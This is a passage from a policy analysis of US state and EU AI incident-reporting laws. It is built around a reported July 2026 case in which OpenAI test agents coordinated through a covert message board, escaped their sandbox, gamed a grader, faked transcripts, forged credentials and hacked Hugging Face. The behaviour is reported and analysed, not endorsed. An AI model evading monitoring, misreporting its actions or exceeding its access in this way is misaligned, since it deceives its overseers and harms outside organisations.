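Cal OES receives the reports through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the California Assembly describes as the state's central hub for coordinating cybersecurity. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, the centre runs a secure online portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports and developers can also submit their risk summaries. The California Department of Technology, which also has duties under the law, directs people there on its page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*.

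The centre is a reasonable place to send the reports because its staff already handle cyberattacks and know the relevant federal agencies. They are less obviously suited to judging whether a model's deception has raised the risk of a biological attack, though Cal OES has been acquiring some expertise. Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* with Singer, Ziosi and others, has since joined the office.

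The portal was ready before the procedures for acting on a report. In August 2026, more than seven months after the law took effect, Snow told legislators that the centre was still establishing standard operating procedures. These would give the state "clear response options" and bring the right agencies together after an extreme incident. His staff had also begun briefing developers on their duties under SB 53, after disclosures that summer that AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems.

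No report of a critical safety incident to Cal OES is publicly known as of 6 December 2026. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow at the hearing whether any had come in through the portal. Snow gave no number but said Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents. The reports are confidential, so Cal OES could have received one without the public learning of it until the yearly total appears.

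An empty portal could mean that no qualifying incident has occurred, which is plausible given how much harm the definition requires, or that companies are not reporting. Bauer-Kahan said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She expected the state to learn more from companies' voluntary disclosures than from reports made under the law. A Cal OES spokesperson defended the threshold to Mission Local, saying that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it leaves open whether the state should hear about the most serious of these incidents.

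An incident might also never reach the portal because the model involved is below the compute threshold. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving such models but doesn't require it. Guru told the hearing that one of the Claude models involved in Anthropic's own incidents was not a frontier model, and she asked whether the threshold should be lower.

Outside groups have questioned compliance with parts of the act other than incident reporting. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a document, but they have no comparable way to check whether it has filed a confidential incident report.

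### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 53 succeeded SB 1047, a stricter bill that the legislature passed in 2024 but Governor Newsom vetoed (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). An early draft of SB 1047 required developers to report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" to a new Frontier Model Division in the Department of Technology (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The final version dropped that division and required developers to report incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

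The final version also started the 72-hour reporting period earlier, when the developer learned of an incident or of facts that would support a reasonable belief that one had occurred. An incident qualified if it "demonstrably" increased the risk of a critical harm through events such as a theft or escape of model weights, a critical failure of controls, or a model acting without a user's request. The developer had to report it even if nobody had been hurt. This rule was much better for early warning than the one California eventually adopted.

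Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. He has an interest in saying so, and a developer could still have disputed whether the attack demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. But the developer would have had to make that argument within three days, and could not have relied on the absence of injuries.

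SB 1047 would also have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely and to hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, which might have stopped a dangerous activity, whereas SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for monetary penalties. Penalties for a first offence under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million for a model that took $100 million of computing power to train. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million.

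Newsom argued that SB 1047's rules, which applied only to the largest and most expensive models, could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. Incident reporting was not his main objection. SB 53 kept the focus on large models but dropped most of SB 1047's controls. By August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, was asking California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

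## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York came closer than California to keeping a reporting rule like the one in SB 1047. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, would have required companies to report a stolen model or a failed safeguard even if no one had been hurt. On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the act's list of reportable incidents with California's. New York kept a shorter deadline than California, 72 hours instead of 15 days, and gave a regulator the power to write rules. The amended act applies from 1 January 2027.

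### The list that New York gave up

Hochul signed the first text expecting the legislature to change it through a chapter amendment, a second bill containing changes agreed before the governor signs the first. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law before reaching a compromise with its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity".

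The text that Hochul signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defined a "safety incident" as a known case of critical harm, or any of four events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm":

- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, malicious use, accidental release or escape of a model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
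- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of a frontier model.

Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI that committed certain crimes with no meaningful human intervention. The four events were reportable even if they caused no harm.

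Suppose a contractor copies the weights of a frontier model that, in the developer's own tests, gave expert help with making a pathogen. The theft of such a model is itself good evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties. If the security team confirmed the theft at 10 a.m. on Sunday, the first text would have required the developer to report it to the state by 10 a.m. on Wednesday. The amended act requires no report unless the theft "results in death or bodily injury", which is too late to warn hospitals about the first attack.

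The first list also had problems. A developer whose tests had found no dangerous abilities could have argued that the theft of its model was not evidence of increased risk. Hochul's complaint about specificity had some basis, because "unauthorized use" could include an employee borrowing a colleague's password, although the requirement for evidence of increased risk would have excluded nearly all such cases.

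The amendment changed much more than the list.

| | Signed in December 2025 | Amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Every frontier developer |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs | Covered if the computing power cost over $5 million | Covered only above 10^26 operations |
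| Who receives the report | The attorney general and the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | The DFS office |
| General deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline for imminent danger | None | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Injunctions under the act | Yes | No |

The change of recipient may matter as much for escalation as the change of definition. Under the first text, reports went straight to the state's emergency managers. They now go to an office inside New York's Department of Financial Services (DFS), so escalation depends on staff there recognising an emergency and deciding to alert someone.

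The first text was to take effect 90 days after it became law, around 19 March 2026. The wider list may therefore have technically applied for about a week before Hochul signed the amendment, which moved the effective date to 2027.

### When the 72 hours begin

Hochul had wanted to adopt California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents and to require reports only of incidents that had definitely occurred. Legislators got both provisions changed, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

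Under the amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026), the reporting deadline runs from either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or the point when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred.

A company makes a determination itself, probably at a meeting with its lawyers, which it can postpone. California's deadline runs from "discovering" an incident, which sounds earlier, but a developer can still say it had discovered only odd behaviour and not yet an incident. Reasonable belief is much harder to postpone because it depends on the facts the company had, whatever it concluded from them. A court could look at the logs an engineer read on Monday and find that the 72 hours began then.

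The rule joins the two starting points with "or", but the earlier deadline is very probably the binding one. A company might argue that it complies if it meets either deadline, so that it could wait for a formal determination however long ago the evidence came in. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) mentioned only "determining" when it described the rule. But the company's reading would make the words about reasonable belief almost redundant, since a company rarely determines that something happened before it has reason to believe it. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, also says that developers must report "any time they reasonably believe" an incident has occurred.

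The difference can be more than a week. Suppose that by 6 p.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer has logs showing that an agent ignored repeated commands to stop, and a message from a hospital saying that the agent then changed a drug pump's settings and injured a patient. The developer's incident committee does not conclude until noon on Tuesday 9 March that the developer had lost control of the model.

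| Rule | Report due |
|---|---|
| New York, counting from reasonable belief | Thursday 4 March, 6 p.m. |
| New York, if the company could wait for its determination | Friday 12 March, noon |
| California, if the developer "discovered" the incident on 1 March | Tuesday 16 March |
| California, if it "discovered" the incident on 9 March | Wednesday 24 March |

The act does not specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's. The company has an incentive to train its engineers to recognise incidents if any engineer's knowledge counts, but to delay reports to senior staff if only their knowledge counts.

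Reasonable belief lowers the standard of proof, but the belief must still be that a critical safety incident "has occurred", so the lower standard gives no earlier warning of a first injury. It helps most with deception, where the developer needs only facts that make it reasonable to believe that catastrophic risk has materially increased, rather than proof.

The amendment added a faster duty for imminent danger. It uses nearly the same words as California's 24-hour rule and has the same weaknesses: the incident must already qualify as critical, and the developer chooses which authority to notify. The better reading is that a company owes both this report and the 72-hour report to DFS, since the two duties don't conflict. But because the 72-hour rule is "subject to" the faster one, a company might treat a call to the police as a substitute for the report to DFS.

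The act also has a limit that could matter for in-house models: it covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company that trains and tests an unreleased model entirely in California may therefore have no obligations to New York under the act if the model hurts someone in Texas. The act leaves unclear whether it would cover the same model if an agent based on it broke into a server in Manhattan. The state could argue that the model was operating partly in New York, while the company would reply that the model was running in California and only its commands had crossed the border.

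### What the DFS office can do

The office's main job is to receive information. It must set up a channel for developers and the public to report incidents, and it must review the developers' reports, though the act sets no deadline for the review. Like Cal OES, it also receives quarterly risk summaries from large developers. A developer needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas in California the developer can choose its own.

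Each large developer must also register by filing a disclosure statement that identifies its owners and offices and gives three contacts for government inquiries. An official trying to reach a company during an attack could find those contacts more useful than anything in the incident report. However, the statute doesn't require the contacts to answer at night, and developers must renew the statement only every two years unless something material changes.

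The DFS office has more freedom than Cal OES to share what it receives. It may send both incident reports and risk summaries to "other governmental entities", a phrase broad enough to include cities and other states. The act tells it to weigh factors such as the severity of the incident, continuing risks and the need for coordination. It may also consider trade secrets and security, which Cal OES must "strongly consider". Narayan (2026) argues in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that New York could send reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Sharing is optional, however. The office's only firm duty is to consider sending reports to the attorney general, so a report could stay inside DFS without reaching the state's emergency managers.

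Publication is much slower. The office publishes a list of registered developers. From 1 January 2028, it will also publish an annual report with anonymised information about incidents. The incident reports themselves are exempt from New York's freedom of information law.

As in California, the office may accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. But New York, unlike California, requires a developer that chooses this route to send the state a copy of each report at the same time as it sends the original to the federal authorities.

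The amended act gives the office no power to stop a model, inspect a company or demand its logs during an incident. The office's own penalties concern registration. After notice and a hearing, it can fine a company $1,000 for each day the company lacks a required disclosure statement or leaves false information uncorrected. It can also collect unpaid fees.

To penalize a developer for failing to report an incident, the attorney general must bring a civil action. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one and, as in California, apply only to large frontier developers. The attorney general can also seek these penalties when a large developer breaks its own safety framework or makes certain misleading statements. In all of these cases, the attorney general can act without the DFS office first finding a violation.

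### Could a rule widen the trigger?

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), California's law leaves changes to its definitions to the legislature, with state agencies making recommendations, while New York gives its regulator direct power to make rules. This raises the question of whether the DFS office could restore something like the first list by itself.

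The act authorises rules "to implement" its provisions. The office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if they would facilitate safety and transparency. The act's expressly open-ended list of examples includes "post-critical safety incident information".

The office could adopt some useful rules with little legal risk. It could define "loss of control" and "deceptive techniques", or specify what kinds of evidence create a reasonable belief. It could also make developers state whether an incident is continuing and what they have done to contain it, and require follow-up reports, which the statute leaves voluntary. Definitions can slightly widen what counts as an incident. For example, if "loss of control" were defined as an agent ignoring a command to stop, a developer could no longer argue that such an agent was under control because it was still pursuing its assigned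 task.

A rule that defined every theft of model weights as a critical safety incident would probably fail, because the statutory definition covers only thefts that result in death or bodily injury. The office would do better to require a separate report on stolen weights or escaped agents. It has the power to add reporting requirements, and the rulemaking clause does not expressly limit them to critical safety incidents.

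A developer would have a decent argument against such a rule in court, because the office would be restoring a list, including theft and escape of weights, that lawmakers had passed and then repealed. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down smoking restrictions that a state health council had adopted after the legislature repeatedly failed to agree on its own. The office could answer that the council relied on a very general mandate, whereas the RAISE Act specifically mentions additional reporting. That answer seems strong enough to make the rule worth attempting, but too uncertain to plan an emergency system around before a court has ruled.

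Such a rule might also be enforceable through penalties. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to transmit a document "required to be published or transmitted under this article". A report that the office required by rule would arguably be such a document, even if the event reported wasn't a critical safety incident.

Some supporters of the RAISE Act are already seeking new legislation. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposed second version that would give regulators more authority to scrutinise how companies develop models.

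### How far the office has got

The DFS office now has a name, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. On 21 September 2026, Hochul announced its first full-time hire, Marc Gilman, formerly head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). As deputy director, he will oversee the law's introduction.

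The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, with Cristy Phillips as its incoming leader (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)). The unit was still hiring. In September, James's office had also publicised a whistleblower portal for technology workers. The whistleblower portal may matter more in New York than elsewhere because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section like those in the California and Illinois laws.

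EconoTimes describes the portal and the 72-hour duty but mentions no rules on incident reporting. An ordinary New York rule needs a public comment period, so a rule the office first proposed in December could not bind companies on 1 January. In the first months, developers may have to work out what "loss of control" means from the statute alone, as they have in California.

### Illinois's SB 315

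Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the amended RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). SB 315 covers the same four kinds of incident as the other two state laws, so it also omits thefts and escapes that have not yet injured anyone.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets a clearer reporting deadline than New York's law. A frontier developer must report an incident within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that it has occurred. The act does not mention a determination, so a company can't claim to be waiting for one. The 24-hour duty for imminent danger is the same as in the other two states. Illinois limits its registration rule to models that a company develops, deploys or operates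 at least partly in the state, but the reporting rule has no such limit.

The report goes simultaneously to the attorney general and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which is a single agency. New York dropped nearly the same arrangement. Illinois's design is the best of the three for a government that wants to use the report as an escalation trigger, because emergency managers receive it directly and under an early deadline.

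Illinois's agency and attorney general have less freedom than New York's office to share incident reports. They may send them only to the same kinds of recipient that Cal OES can, after weighing the same risks, which excludes other states, local governments and private companies. The reports are exempt from Illinois's Freedom of Information Act.

Illinois could stop receiving any incident reports directly from developers. The agency must designate any federal rules that meet certain conditions, including equivalent or stricter incident reporting and independent audits. A developer that follows a designated rule counts as complying with SB 315, and Illinois, unlike New York, doesn't require copies of its federal reports.

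The operative sections of SB 315 also lack a rulemaking clause like New York's, so widening the list would probably require a new statute. The maximum penalties match New York's, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits cover the act's section on safety frameworks, but the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could therefore approve a company's written procedure for responding to incidents without checking whether the company had reported the ones it found.

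## The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. No human had told them to do this. California's SB 53 and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act were both in force, so the attack shows fairly well what such laws do when an AI system behaves alarmingly. The attack injured nobody, which matters a great deal under California's law but much less under the EU's.

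### Warning signs from May to early July

The incident began with tasks that agents could not complete. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent in a training run on 8 May had to fill in a spreadsheet from files on Google Drive but had no internet access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, a program that OpenAI ran on its research network so that agents could install software. Four days later, another agent that lacked a file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, which let them communicate even though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

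By 26 May, some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the open internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access. But the leaders who handled the security response in early July still did not know about the board or why it mattered.

On 26 June, agents took administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The activity continued until it overloaded Artifactory on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the break-in, took the program offline and closed the routes it knew about. It resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

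### The attack

The test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a specified software flaw and bring back a string of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

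On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet and rebuilt the board. The best outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produced with a researcher from Redwood Research. It counts roughly 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

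The agents worked out within hours how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper behind the test, and their written reasoning shows that they expected a grader to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. So hundreds of them divided up the work of fooling the grader. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

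On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used stolen access and previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined in. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, downloaded four private code repositories and gained the equivalent of administrator control over a connected cluster of machines. Some agents refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But METR found that the participants included over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand.

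Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the company's first count of more than 17,000 automated actions "in a matter of hours". The California Assembly quotes a later figure from Politico of 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

### How the companies and the public found out

After losing access to Hugging Face, agents attacked OpenAI's own network. On 19 July, they gained administrator control of a research cluster and access to its cloud credentials. An alert about unusual activity finally led OpenAI to discover the wider incident.

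| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an autonomous agent, without knowing whose it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | The alert at OpenAI |
| 20 July | The companies compare stolen credentials and find that they match; OpenAI stops the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement publicly |
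| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the internal model |
| 28 July | OpenAI adds that the agents also used four accounts on four other services |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three intrusions by its own models |
| 10 August | California legislators question OpenAI, Anthropic and Cal OES |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI also disclosed the events to the EU's AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch. A spokesperson said the company had been in contact with law enforcement and other government authorities.

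OpenAI could have discovered the agents' activity much earlier. It already monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### What the investigators agreed not to examine

The two METR staff members and the Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. Their agreement with OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, and it excluded several subjects:

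- the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards;
- the extent of the security breach;
- the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies;
- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern of similar incidents.

The dates also excluded the message board's origins in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR says nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

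Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that there was "an open question of what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it." This is the most important gap for a reporting law, because every reporting clock in these laws starts with something the company knows. The outside investigators had agreed not to assess how the company handled what it knew.

The evidence of deception is also limited because METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to analyse transcripts that were far too long for three people to read. METR warns that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing and may have been too charitable.

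### California's three categories that require harm

Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Snow did not say which part of the definition the hack failed to meet, and neither did a Cal OES spokesperson in a later statement, so each part is worth checking.

Both models are very probably large enough for SB 53 to apply to them. OpenAI describes the internal model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the law also covers unreleased models.

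The attack injured nobody, so it could not qualify under the categories for model weights or loss of control, even if 700 agents attacking another company were out of control in the ordinary sense. The category for harm from a catastrophic risk fits better in one respect, because the agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight. But nothing suggests damage close to $1 billion, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. The attack would qualify only on the widest reading of when such a risk has "materialized", which Cal OES evidently did not adopt.

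The result differs from what the bill's supporters had described. A California State Senate press release about SB 53 gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of incidents that companies would have to report. The July attack was a major cyber-attack and arguably also involved loss of model control.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

The case for reporting the incident in California depends on the deception category, because that category doesn't require harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the incident might meet some of the category's conditions but found it "far less clear" that it met all of them. Nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. The reports of 26 August supplied much of the evidence on that question.

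The agents used techniques that most people would call deceptive. METR found that they had developed a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those METR reviewed, contained such fakes. All the fakes METR found were small tests, though more skilful ones would have been harder to detect. Agents also forged administrator credentials that OpenAI's systems accepted. OpenAI could argue with some justification that forging credentials is ordinary hacking, and that calling it deception would extend the word to almost any break-in, but this argument is very weak for the falsified transcripts.

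SB 53 requires the deception to be *against the developer*. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool an automated grader, never a human, but the grader would have been acting for OpenAI. Similarly, somebody who lies on an online tax return deceives the tax authority, even if only a computer reads the form. It should not matter that no such grader existed, because the law covers the techniques the model used, whether or not they worked. One agent also used stolen credentials to propose malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under a harmless-looking description, but this would not meet the condition because the target was another company.

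The purpose must be to subvert the developer's *controls or monitoring*. The grader looks much more like a control than a test because the agents expected it to enforce a rule about how they solved the task. OpenAI could still argue that a grader measures performance, so fooling it is cheating on a test rather than escaping supervision. The forged credentials are a simpler case because their only purpose was to get past access controls.

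Commentators disagree about whether SB 53's exemption for evaluations covers OpenAI's test. KQED reads the law as expressly excluding this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading of the exemption is better. They point out that the law exempts only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and that ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skill on a specific task in a controlled environment. METR adds that the agents were instructed to use only the intended flaw, so the cheating they tried to conceal was against the rules of the test.

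In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the evaluation prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI could argue in its defense that such a test should bring out attempts to get around security controls. This argument might cover the escape from the test environment, but it does not fit faking a transcript well.

### Did the attack show a greater risk of catastrophe?

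The deception must also occur in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to meet. They argue that most improvements in AI capability increase the harm an agent could do, and that an attack that injured nobody and caused limited financial loss falls far short of mass casualties.

The opposing case is also reasonable. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. The July attack involved both. It may only have revealed abilities the models already had, but "demonstrates" is a natural word for revealing a risk.

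OpenAI's own public statements would also make it awkward for the company to tell a court that the incident showed no material increase in risk. Its August account calls the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world, and its technical report describes a "critical shift in the security landscape". One of the outside investigators, writing personally on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

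Still, OpenAI could consistently see the incident as a warning that more capable agents will be very dangerous and believe that these particular agents had not made 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage materially more likely.

Based on the evidence public by the end of August, the incident probably met every condition for deception except possibly the increase in catastrophic risk, which a court could decide either way. Snow's answer now looks too confident, but it was understandable on 10 August, 16 days before METR published its findings about the transcripts. SB 53 also gave Cal OES no way to compel the evidence it needed to check its conclusion.

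In late June, agents first became administrators of Artifactory by submitting a forged token, and OpenAI knew by 5 July that somebody had compromised the program at administrator level. A report to California then could have preceded the attack on Hugging Face and given the state its most useful warning. But this event was less likely to be reportable, because the argument for a material increase in catastrophic risk was much weaker before the agents had broken into another company's servers.

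### The same facts in New York and Illinois

If the same attack happened in 2027, when both states' laws will be in force, whether OpenAI had to report it would again depend on deception and catastrophic risk. OpenAI would have slightly less room to wait, because it would have to report once it had facts that made it reasonable to think the deception had shown a material increase in catastrophic risk. New York might also struggle to show that a research model on OpenAI's internal network had the necessary link to the state.

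The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Hochul first signed would have made a report much more likely, because the July attack involved two of the events it listed: a model acting autonomously and a critical failure of technical controls. OpenAI could still have disputed whether there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", but nobody would have needed to decide whether fooling a grader counts as deceiving a company.

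### The EU and the model that OpenAI never released

The relevant duty under the AI Act is in Article 55. Article 73 doesn't apply, because agents taking a hacking test are not a high-risk AI system. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the incident was reportable under the Act.

The main objection is that the model most responsible for the attack was never on the market. On 28 July, OpenAI described it as an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release". Article 55 therefore doesn't apply to it on the narrow reading of the Act, and even on the wider reading, a research prototype is among the hardest cases to bring under it.

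GPT-5.6 Sol provides a way around the objection, because it was already on sale. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents did more than read the message board:

- one ran code on a Hugging Face server and obtained temporary credentials;
- one copied part of a private dataset into a public one;
- one read ten protected rows from another dataset.

The agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards, but the EU's Code of Practice treats a less restricted version as the same model. So OpenAI could have a duty to report based on GPT-5.6 Sol alone, without anyone having to decide whether the rules cover unreleased models. OpenAI could argue that the released model played a minor part, since it powered only about one in twenty of the agents and the internal model carried out the main break-in. That defence seems weak, because the Act's definition of a serious incident, as DLA Piper quotes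 it, covers a system that "directly or indirectly leads to" harm and doesn't set a minimum for how much the system must contribute.

It is harder to say which of the Act's four harms occurred. The attack killed or injured nobody and did not irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure. Serious harm to property is doubtful, because the public accounts describe copied data and stolen credentials rather than anything Hugging Face could no longer use.

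The best candidate is an infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which include the EU's data protection rules. METR reports that agents accessed several private database records, and OpenAI says that they got into Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. If that material included personal data about people in the EU, an infringement is plausible. According to the CalMatters transcript, John Lindsay of OpenAI told California legislators that the company had found no evidence of "broad" access to Hugging Face's customer data, which leaves open the possibility of narrower access.

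On the wider reading of the Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, nobody would need to prove any of the four harms, because the attack was plainly a "serious cybersecurity breach".

The case for a duty to report is stronger in the EU than in California, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol happened to be in the same round of tests. Otherwise, OpenAI would have had a reasonable argument that the Act did not apply.

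A company may report an incident out of caution, so OpenAI's disclosure to the AI Office doesn't settle the legal question. The Commission has tried to encourage cautious reporting by making clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes.

### Similar disclosures from Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to search about 141,000 logs from its own cybersecurity tests. It found three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that the models had not broken out of a sandbox. An outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet by mistake, and the real organisations had names very similar to those of the fictional targets.

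These cases are less alarming than OpenAI's in one respect, because Anthropic says the models believed they were still in the exercise. That also makes the cases harder to fit into SB 53's reporting categories. A model that mistakenly attacks the wrong company has not deceived its developer, and no other category applies without an injury or enormous losses. An accidental break-in may still damage the organisations attacked as much as a deliberate one.

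Meta later disclosed that its AI systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the incidents at either company.

### What the authorities did

Hugging Face ended the intrusion into its servers, and OpenAI shut down the tests and the internal model. There is no public sign that any government ordered either company to act.

California's legislature had scheduled its August hearing on AI and cybersecurity before the attack became public. The hearing gave legislators a chance to question OpenAI, which attributed the incident to a combination of three unusual conditions: the improvised message board, an unusually persistent internal model and tests with reduced safeguards. Snow told the hearing that California was better prepared than a few other states but could not "rest on its laurels". The same day, Governor Newsom announced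 an AI cyber defence programme within the Cal OES centre that receives SB 53 reports.

Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI but had little success, according to Mission Local. The EU's AI Office eventually used its power to request information.

State attorneys general were more forceful, and they relied on powers unrelated to incident reports. Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces that the state had joined a 15-state coalition seeking answers from the company. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) went further on 24 August and issued a subpoena, which compels a response, in an investigation into OpenAI's safeguards. Alabama has no incident-reporting law like California's, so the subpoena presumably rests on the office's general authority.

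California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also opened an investigation. According to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Bonta said his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He was also watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The article does not list SB 53 among these laws.

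Bonta also had leverage from a binding agreement with OpenAI, which the attorney general had signed before clearing the company's for-profit restructuring in 2025. The agreement contained security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The state could therefore ask whether OpenAI had kept those commitments, regardless of whether the attack met the definition of a critical safety incident. California's Government Code also gives the attorney general a general power to issue subpoenas during investigations. On 16 November, the state sued OpenAI over the attack, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

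## The German wiki and RubyGems incidents: one reported to Brussels, one not

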